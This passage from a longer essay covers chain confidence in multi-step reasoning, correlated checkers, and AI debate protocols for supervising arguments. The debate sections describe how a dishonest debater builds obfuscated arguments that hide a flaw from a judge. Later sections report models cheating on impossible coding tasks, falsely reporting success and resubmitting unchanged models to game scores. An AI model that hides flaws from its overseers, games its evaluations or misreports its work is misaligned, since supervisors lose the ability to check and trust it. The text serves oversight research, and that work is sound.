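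Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, develops a simpler objection from Thomas Reid, that a check that supports a belief should strengthen it, even if the check is fallible. Millican compares a message passed down a line of people with several witnesses reporting the same event. Each extra person in the line is another chance to garble the message, but each extra witness makes the event more likely, even one who tells the truth only 51% of the time. The steps of an argument are like the people in the line, whereas separate checks of one claim are like the witnesses. Much confusion about long reasoning comes from calculating the probability in one case as if it were the other.

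Millican also denies that reason requires anyone to continue the regress. Suppose someone solves a quadratic equation, stands to lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong, and has solved 95% of such equations correctly. They should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance against a mistake. They would have reason to adjust the 95% only if they had a record of how accurate such estimates had been, for instance one showing that they were regularly three points too high. Similarly, if a model states 95% confidence and is then asked how sure it is of the 95%, the second number is of no use until somebody has compared many such numbers with the truth.

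### The probability that every step is right

Hume also observed that any long sum breaks down into additions of two single numbers, so if every small addition were certain, the total would be too. Any doubt about the total must therefore come from the small additions, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much there is.

Let p₁ be the probability that the first step is right, p₂ the probability that the second is right given that the first is, and so on, each time supposing that all the earlier steps are right. Chain confidence is then exactly

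p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses this form for questions that need several facts in sequence. Each factor takes the earlier steps into account, so errors need not be independent. Measuring step accuracy for this purpose requires the same condition, which means counting the steps of each chain only up to and including the first wrong one.

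A common simplification gives every step the same error probability ε and treats the errors as independent. Chain confidence after n steps is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) bounds from above by e^(−εn). For small ε the two are almost equal, so chain confidence falls to one half after about 0.69/ε steps. By this formula, if one step in a thousand goes wrong, a proof of more than seven hundred steps has probably failed. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) uses this example to show how badly the formula fits mathematicians' confidence in long proofs.

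A monitor often has rough estimates of how reliable each step is, but no information about whether errors tend to occur together. These estimates still limit the probability that every step is correct. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities (or zero, if the sum is more than 1), because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed that sum. It is at most the probability that the least reliable step is correct.

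| How the errors occur, with each step right 95% of the time | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same chain | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| All in the same chains | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the top row, each step introduces an error into a different 5% of the chains. In the bottom row, all the errors fall in the same 5%, which could happen if the model misreads the question and gets everything wrong from there. Real errors probably share some causes, in which case the formula that assumes independent errors overestimates the chance that a chain contains one.

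The limits are more useful for rejecting an argument than for accepting one. If a monitor has good reason to assign one essential step a confidence of 0.3, confidence in the whole chain is at most 0.3, however the errors are related. If ten steps each have a confidence of 0.95, confidence in the chain can be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95.

Counting every sentence as a step makes the upper limit on a conclusion's uncertainty, its probability of being wrong, needlessly high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the theorem that a valid argument's conclusion has an uncertainty no greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties, along with a refinement by the logician Ernest Adams that gives less weight to less essential premises. Suppose a conclusion needs a lemma that is wrong with probability 1/11 and at least one of two further claims, each wrong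 with probability 2/11. The text also contains an aside, wrong with probability 4/11, that the conclusion doesn't need. Adding all four uncertainties gives a limit of 9/11, and leaving out the aside reduces it to 5/11. Adams's method also halves the weight of the two alternative claims, because either one is enough, which lowers the limit to 3/11. A monitor who can work out which steps the conclusion depends on can therefore get a much tighter limit without learning anything new about any step.

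### Overconfident steps

Suppose a model's stated confidence in each step is 95%, but 85% of its steps are correct. For simplicity, assume the errors are independent.

| Steps | Chain confidence from the stated numbers | Actual chance that every step is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9.2 |

A modest overstatement of confidence at each step becomes a threefold overstatement after ten steps and a ninefold one after twenty. But the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy is widest at about ten steps, at 0.40, and then shrinks because both approach zero. A test that measures only the average gap could therefore make a model seem better calibrated on very long arguments, even though its relative error is growing.

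Correcting a model's confidence estimate is easy if steps it rates at 95% are known to be right 85% of the time. But in long arguments even tiny calibration errors matter. Over a hundred steps, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a chain confidence of 0.37, and 0.98 gives 0.13. Telling these two accuracies apart takes several hundred graded steps, and in research somebody with the right expertise has to grade each one.

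Some methods do not multiply probabilities. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, point out that multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer lowers the scores of long answers because of their polite phrases and transitions. They also worry that other methods give high overall confidence to answers whose early steps were doubtful. They use a running average instead. After each step, the new score is δ times the confidence of that step plus (1 − δ) times the old score, where the constant δ sets how much recent steps count. They tested this method with two small open-weight models on Chinese university entrance mathematics and on questions about cause and effect. It had the lowest calibration error in three of the four comparisons. On the mathematics questions, the error with one model was 3.6%, against 14% for a plain average of word probabilities.

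That is a good result for predicting whether a final answer is right, but a running average still loses early doubts. Suppose a ten-step argument has a confidence of 0.95 on every step except the third, which has 0.2. With δ = 0.4, a value in the range that Mao and Venkat found to work well, the score drops to 0.65 at the third step and recovers to 0.94 by the tenth. The product of the ten numbers is 0.13. For a proof, in which one wrong step can invalidate everything after it, the product is far closer to the probability that the whole argument is correct.

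### Long arguments with a few hard steps

The formula with equal step accuracy predicts a smooth decline, which real models do not always show. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with one to twelve steps, each depending on the step before. Most of the models solved everything up to four steps, then deteriorated, and none solved any problem with eleven or twelve. GPT-4o mini went from 100% at four steps to 0% at five. The paper attributes the pattern to small errors multiplying and gives a 5% error per step as an illustration, but that rate would leave 54% of twelve-step problems solved. There must be another cause, most likely that later steps are harder because the model has more to keep track of. These are also older models, and the isolated scores of 25% and 50% suggest only a handful of problems at each length.

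Doubt can also grow more slowly than the average step accuracy suggests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that a model's mistakes concentrate on a few consequential decisions, so accuracy need not fall exponentially with length. Suppose an argument has 97 routine steps, each right 99.99% of the time, and three hard steps, each right 80% of the time. Its chain confidence is 0.51, and adding a hundred more routine steps reduces it only to 0.50. A prediction based only on the original argument's average step accuracy, about 99.4%, would give 0.29 for the longer argument.

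*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) applies this idea to results often cited as evidence for steep decay. In a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones. On this reading, accuracy falls because nearly every operation in a multiplication is a hard decision and longer numbers need more of them. This explains part of the drop. Three-digit multiplication involves 9 single-digit products and four-digit multiplication involves 16, so if accuracy per product stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 59% to about 39%. To reach 4%, the number of hard decisions would have to grow about sixfold, or each decision would have to become harder as the numbers get longer.

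Both departures affect how a monitor should use limited time. If the risk is concentrated in three steps out of two hundred, checking ten steps at random will usually miss all three. The monitor has to find the hard steps first, and First Proof's referees found that a model's even tone gives little help with this.

### Repairing steps

So far the model never corrects itself. Suppose that a check follows each step, carried out by the model, another model or a person. It fixes a share d of the wrong steps and, through false alarms, spoils a share f of the right ones. If a step is right with probability p before the check, afterwards it is right with probability

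p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

With p = 0.85, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the probability that a step is correct after the check is 0.8075 + 0.09 = 0.8975. The check raises chain confidence from 0.20 to 0.34 over ten steps, and from 0.04 to 0.11 over twenty. Even though the check fixes most errors and rarely spoils a correct step, a ten-step argument is still wrong about two times in three.

Without false alarms (f = 0), step accuracy would be 0.94 and ten steps would all be right 54% of the time. False alarms matter so much because right steps far outnumber wrong ones. The check does harm overall when the share of steps it turns from right to wrong, pf, exceeds the share it corrects, (1 − p)d. In this example, that happens when f is above about 0.106.

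| Step accuracy before the check | Highest tolerable share of right steps spoiled, when the check fixes 60% of wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10.6% |
| 0.95 | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% |

The limit gets stricter as models improve. The same reviewer that helped last year's model could make this year's worse, because it now has fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to spoil.

Each further round of checking helps less. In the example, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.8975, then to 0.914 and 0.920, and it can never exceed d/(d + f) = 0.6/0.65, or about 0.923. As with Maurice's doubts, an endless series settles at a fixed value. Even with unlimited checking of this quality, a ten-step argument would have a chain confidence of about 0.45. That figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each new round has a fresh 60% chance of fixing an error that earlier rounds missed.

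### When errors do not carry forward

A conclusion can be true despite a wrong step if nothing later depends on that step, if another error cancels it, or if the conclusion is true for other reasons, as is probably the case with ProofCouncil's unproved claim about matroids. Let c be chain confidence and r the chance that the conclusion is true if some step is wrong. The conclusion is then true with probability c + (1 − c)r. On a yes-or-no question where r is 0.5, a chain confidence of only 0.20 gives a right answer 60% of the time. Test scores on final answers can therefore make reasoning appear much sounder than it is. When nobody has settled whether a statement is true, a proof of it has to be judged by its argument, and a conclusion that happens to be true does not make up for a wrong step.

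A trusted check in the middle of an argument keeps earlier errors from affecting later steps. If each step of a twenty-step argument is right 85% of the time, confidence in the conclusion is 0.04. If proof software confirms the result of step ten, only the last ten steps can still fail, and confidence rises to 0.20. Without such a check, an early error can affect everything built on it, sometimes including other people's papers.

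A second route to the same result also reduces the chance of error. Viteri and DeDeo compare one line of 2k steps with two independent lines of k steps that lead to the same point. With k = 5 and a 5% chance of error per step, the single line has a 40% chance of failing, while the chance that both short lines fail is only 5%. Proofs written by people contain many such connections, because they refer back to the same claims from different places.

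Viteri and DeDeo mapped which claims depend on which in 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and in four human works, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They then simulated a reasoner whose belief in each claim depends on the claims that support it and the claims that follow from it. With a 1% error rate per step, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.93 for all 48 Coq proofs. For the four-colour theorem, it reached 0.989, although the part of the proof they analysed has 12,407 claims. If those claims formed a single chain, confidence in the theorem would be practically zero. Groups of tightly linked claims, called modules, helped keep doubt in one part of a proof from spreading to the rest.

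The simulation measures how confident a reasoner becomes, and Viteri and DeDeo say clearly that the same kind of model fits false beliefs as well as true ones. Part of the confidence comes from conclusions that lend support to their premises, and this kind of inference can be rational. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) shows that someone who thinks a claim would make a consequence more likely should believe the claim more after finding that the consequence is true. Suppose a lemma is 50% likely to be true and implies that a certain number is even, and that the number would be even only 20% of the time if the lemma were false. Once someone computes the number and finds it even, the lemma is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% likely to be true. Checking an easy consequence may be the best test there is for a hard-to-test claim.

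The same habit misleads when the conclusion is in doubt. According to Viteri and DeDeo, proofs about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a solid's corners, edges and faces, had gaps for a long time because people found the steps obviously true and neglected flaws in more basic claims. In their simulation, too much trust in the conclusion makes belief in the whole proof depend on that trust. A model asked to prove a statement starts with the conclusion, so the conclusion's plausibility can hide a bad step from both the model and its reader.

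### Checking one claim several times

Evidence from independent checks accumulates as it does from independent witnesses. Reid was right that a favourable check strengthens belief, even when the check is fallible. Suppose a ten-step argument has a chain confidence of 0.20, and a checker passes every sound argument and 10% of flawed ones. Of 100 such arguments, it passes the 20 sound ones and 8 flawed ones, so an argument that passes is 71% likely to be sound.

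A second checker with the same miss rate should do much better still. If the two are independent, both miss a flaw 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and an argument that passes both is 96% likely to be sound. But if their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss a flaw is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. An argument that passes both checks is then 82% likely to be sound. The second checker has cut the misses roughly in half, when a naive calculation promised a tenfold reduction.

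How much a third or thirtieth checker helps depends on why the checkers' misses are correlated. Suppose that about 5.3% of flaws are invisible to every available checker, and each checker independently misses 5% of the others. This gives the figures above, a miss rate of 10% for each checker and 5.5% for two together. Adding checkers can catch more of the visible flaws, but the joint miss rate will never fall below 5.3%. An error in Liu's number theory draft survived twelve rounds of review by leading models. If the twelve checks were independent and each missed 10% of flaws, this would happen once in a trillion times, so shared blind spots are a far better explanation.

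Arbuzov and colleagues argue that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its errors at decisive points mostly differ between attempts, which would explain why taking the majority answer improves accuracy so much. To the extent that they are right, voting removes wrong guesses but leaves confident errors in place.

Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of valid steps, independently from step to step, it flags something in 40% of valid ten-step arguments. Two such checkers, independent of each other, flag something in 64% of them. A monitor who rejected every flagged argument would then discard most of the valid ones, so someone has to examine the flags, usually an expert if the claims are hard to test.

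Measuring the correlation between two checkers' misses requires arguments with known flaws, because otherwise no one can count how often both checkers miss a flaw. Their agreement on new material does not reveal the flaws they both missed, as with the two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study.

### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Some arguments end in a very small probability. A report might calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

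P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million. The total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Most of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

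One in a thousand is not a pessimistic rate for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most retractions are for honest mistakes. They distinguish three kinds of flaw: a slip in the calculation, an omission from the model, and an inadequate background theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that lacked radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught either error.

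They applied this to particle colliders, which some people feared could create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth. An influential analysis of the Brookhaven collider in the United States put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. Even if the errors coincided as much as possible, that chance would still be one in 10,000, far above the calculated risk. The analysis relied on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions have not destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. The Earth's own survival is weak evidence, because observers exist only where their planet has survived. The two closed the gap with a new calculation, which put the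 risk below one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at an Oxford conference, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, so it cannot be the overall probability of a disaster.

Doubt about an argument could also lower the estimate, but Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly every alternative is higher. A more serious objection is that the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They concede that for the colliders nobody has much idea of its value. In the example above, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion. A bad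 argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so P(X | not A) should depend on everything else people know about the risk. For dropping a pencil, it is negligible.

For many safety assessments of AI systems, that remaining risk is not negligible. Suppose an assessment estimates the chance of serious harm at one in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a flaw that matters, in which case the risk would be 2%. The overall risk is then about one in 900. The supervisor learns more from how often such assessments have turned out wrong than from a more precise estimate. Hume recommended the same check on past errors for mathematicians.

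Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own correction, which gives an estimate of one in a million instead of the report's one in a billion. If there is a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of the corrected estimate but still a hundred times the report's.

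The best way to reduce the remaining risk is to add a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each fail once in a thousand times, both fail once in a million. Even a weak dependence removes most of this gain. With a correlation of only 0.1, the formula for two checkers gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. In their safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Mangano try to keep their arguments independent. They argue that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument relies on observations of stars, so it can hold even if the theory of evaporation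 is wrong.

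## Theory: supervising an argument that no one can check whole

Extra checkers help only if they check the right steps. A supervisor who has time to check only a few steps of a long argument has to choose which ones, and one proposal is to train a second AI system to choose them.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human who could not have checked the whole answer decides who wins. Developers then train both systems on the verdicts.

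The defender breaks its claim into parts that together imply it. The attacker disputes one part, the defender breaks that part up in turn, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If every claim has ten parts and the debate goes four levels deep, the judge examines only one of the 10,000 small claims at the end of the full argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function's steps, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the program uses a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

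Debate works if the attacker can always tell which part of the argument is false. The original proof ensured this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how little a judge would need to examine under the same assumption, and lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### A flaw that neither side can find

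Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found ways to stop evasive answers and shifting definitions, but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Their simplest example uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The debate, slightly tidied, goes as follows.

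1. Both debaters run the quick test, so both know that the number is not prime. The dishonest one says that it is.
2. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater splits the candidates up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor.
3. One of these claims is false. The honest debater has to dispute one, and it doesn't know which.
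4. If it picks the wrong one, the rest of the debate is about a true claim, and the judge correctly sides with the dishonest debater.
5. If it picks the right one, the dishonest debater splits that range again. For a 617-digit number, it takes about a thousand splits to reach a range small enough to check.

An honest debater that could choose correctly every time would be able to factor the number.

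The honest debater can offer its own argument, made up of the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can answer that some step of that proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. Each debater has then given the judge a complicated argument, and its opponent insists that the argument has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

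Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and errors in a short proof are not. Their method from formal logic is harder to recognise. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F". Otherwise it is A. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

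An honest opponent with no further information should give each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they are all the same, so they don't help distinguish right claims from wrong ones. Each claim is about 99.9% likely to be right, yet the chance that all of them are right is zero.

This is why honesty doesn't help a debater that lacks the knowledge. It can truthfully say that the argument has a flaw it can't locate, but the judge can't check this, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. An honest defender would win if it could convince the judge that any flaw in its argument would be easy to find. But its confidence may come from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than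 they can write down such steps.

One team also built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, including one about icebergs. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two partly expanded honest arguments already had about 30 claims each, and the debaters' widest disagreement on a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. The team studied only a few questions and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, but its experience shows that people can build such arguments outside cryptography.

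Barnes and Christiano concluded that supervisors can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Such arguments are either short or robust enough to survive several wrong steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) found a way for an honest debater to beat a dishonest one that has far more computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge.

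### Estimating instead of finding

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which nobody has to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

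Next, the prover breaks up the chosen part and the estimator assigns probabilities to the pieces, which imply a new probability for the whole part. If the probability moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the size of the move and the estimator loses the same amount. For example, if the prover says 0.7 is too low and the new probability is 0.9, the prover gains 0.2. If it is 0.6, the prover loses 0.1. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new probability. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that lies early and gets caught late still loses overall. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first guess.

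Suppose the prover's claim has ten parts and is false because one part is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part 0.9. The prover picks a part and says that 0.9 is too low. If the judge settles the matter next, the prover gains 0.1 when the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw gains the prover nothing. The estimator can therefore do its job without telling the parts apart, as long as the prover can't improve on its probabilities.

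Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can do this, on average over many questions, with comparable computing power up to a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. Ten parts would multiply the work by about a billion. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator needs the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one.

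Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a debate system. They used a one-billion-parameter language model for both roles, on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. The models did not become more truthful, and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou attribute this to a general mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can reach. An experiment with such a small model is weak evidence for so general a conclusion, but it shows that incentives that are good in theory aren't enough.

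### Arguments that depend on every part

The protocol should also reward a prover whose answer is true. To guarantee this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the prover be able to answer every part correctly, so a model that guessed its way to a true conclusion is not guaranteed to win. They also require the argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

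Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, the defender must have misdescribed at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random exposes the defender about one time in four. If the defender says 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could make the claim false, and a random check may find it only one time in 50.

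| How the conclusion depends on 99 parts | ρ | Debates needed to catch a false claim, on average, with four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 said to be true | 3.9 | up to about 230 |
| Majority, 50 said to be true | 50 | up to about 6 million |
| Every part must be true | 99 | up to about 96 million |

Li and colleagues use this in a simpler protocol. The attacker can either show that the defender's argument is too sensitive to single parts, in which case the defender loses, or pick a part to pursue, with probabilities calculated from how much each part matters. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns verdicts. The number of verdicts needed to find the flaw grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels.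 The stability condition therefore limits what debate can do without further assumptions about the judge.

Suppose a true argument needs all ten of its parts, each part needs all ten of its own parts, and so on for four levels. A dishonest estimator can give the conclusion a probability of 0 by claiming that exactly one part is false, while giving each part 0.9. It can do the same at the next three levels with 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. When the judge confirms a part at the last level, the honest prover earns only 0.0001. An honest estimator would give the same numbers for a false argument with one hidden flaw. Telling the two cases apart would take about 10,000 debates, so the protocol in effect rejects both.

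Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. They think conclusions that rest on imprecise human judgements should not depend on every judgement being right. The equilibrium proof depended on every step, as most mathematical proofs do, and they suggest leaving such claims to Lean and keeping debate for empirical evidence. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscation. A supervisor could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, but it is hard to do that and still accept the correct ones.

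The theory itself was hard to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Wrong assessments without deception

Debate is designed for a system that might lie. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could also mislead their supervisors about safety without intending to. They are criticizing a plan to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

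Under this plan, each generation of AI agents helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates how likely it is that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Some of the tasks involved have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a powerful agent a real chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. Bowkis and colleagues think four features of AI-conducted research make its errors harder to catch than human researchers' errors.

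Developers train models on human approval, which removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80 and conclude that the research is ten times better, but 28 errors remain, and the share that review catches has fallen from 80% to 29%.

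Current models sometimes present failed work as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible.

**Unfamiliar mistakes.** A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it. The mistake takes seconds to correct once noticed. Models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so they could recognize a test from details that no reviewer would check.

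**Correlated evidence.** Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers all clear it. Each paper would always clear a safe agent and would wrongly clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about six in a million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption about how models work and would therefore clear any agent. The chance of scheming is then almost 5%. Treating the papers as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 8,000, even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

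The papers may share an assumption, a method, the weights of the model that wrote them or the biases of the people who reviewed them. Some of these links are easy to see, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair is independent. A new ability in the next agent could also invalidate many papers at once. If an agent selected a few key papers, the links would be simpler, but the supervisor would have to trust the selection.

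Stable arguments offer partial protection here. If each part has a 5% chance of being wrong and ρ is 4, the conclusion is wrong at most 20% of the time, however the errors are correlated. But 20% is far too high for a safety assessment, and lowering that bound requires knowing how the parts depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think debate protocols can't yet produce such assessments. They also doubt that breaking up a question always leads to parts that a human can judge. For example, it may be hard to judge how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a powerful one, however far the question is broken down.

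**Arguments beyond human evaluation.** A model's argument may rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers then couldn't confirm the argument or find its mistakes. They would have to rely on the model's track record, and for safety claims about more powerful systems, that record comes from weaker ones.

### Three replies

Scientists make many mistakes and correct them by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues agree that trial and error works where tests are easy, but say it works less well in fields such as psychology. They also argue that a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the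 error.

That reply is strong for a system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe, but weaker for today's systems, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can learn from those failures which kinds of assessment turn out wrong. Whether the lessons hold for much more capable systems depends on how different those systems are, which is the same question Collins raises about the substitute signal.

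Human research also contains errors, shared assumptions and poor judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They give reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones, but have not measured whether this is true. Supervisors who know that AI research contains hidden errors could give it less weight, and would then learn more slowly but not become overconfident. However, it is hard to decide how much less weight to give it. In the example of the ten papers, trusting each one somewhat less would barely help. If supervisors assumed that each paper wrongly cleared a scheming agent 50% of the time instead of 30%, the calculation that treats the papers as independent would still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

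The third reply is to give AI researchers only tasks with objective measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten known failures, including giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and answering confidently instead of signalling doubt. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods and tried each on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions or an additional benchmark that the researchers held back.

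On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

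Selection can favor errors that pass an objective benchmark, just as it can favor errors that pass a human reviewer. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the chosen methods still lowered the score for following instructions on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was big enough to fail the check, but drops on all ten failures are unlikely to be chance.

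People also have to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues first wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. Another version of the study with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), contrasts benchmarks fixed in advance with "open-ended human judgment". That is more accurate, because people judged beforehand what the benchmarks measure. In an early trial on a stronger model, the team replaced the public benchmarks with automated audits, in which a model judges behaviour in invented scenarios. This brought back some of the judgement that the benchmarks had avoided. An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained by Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%, against 72% for the released model.

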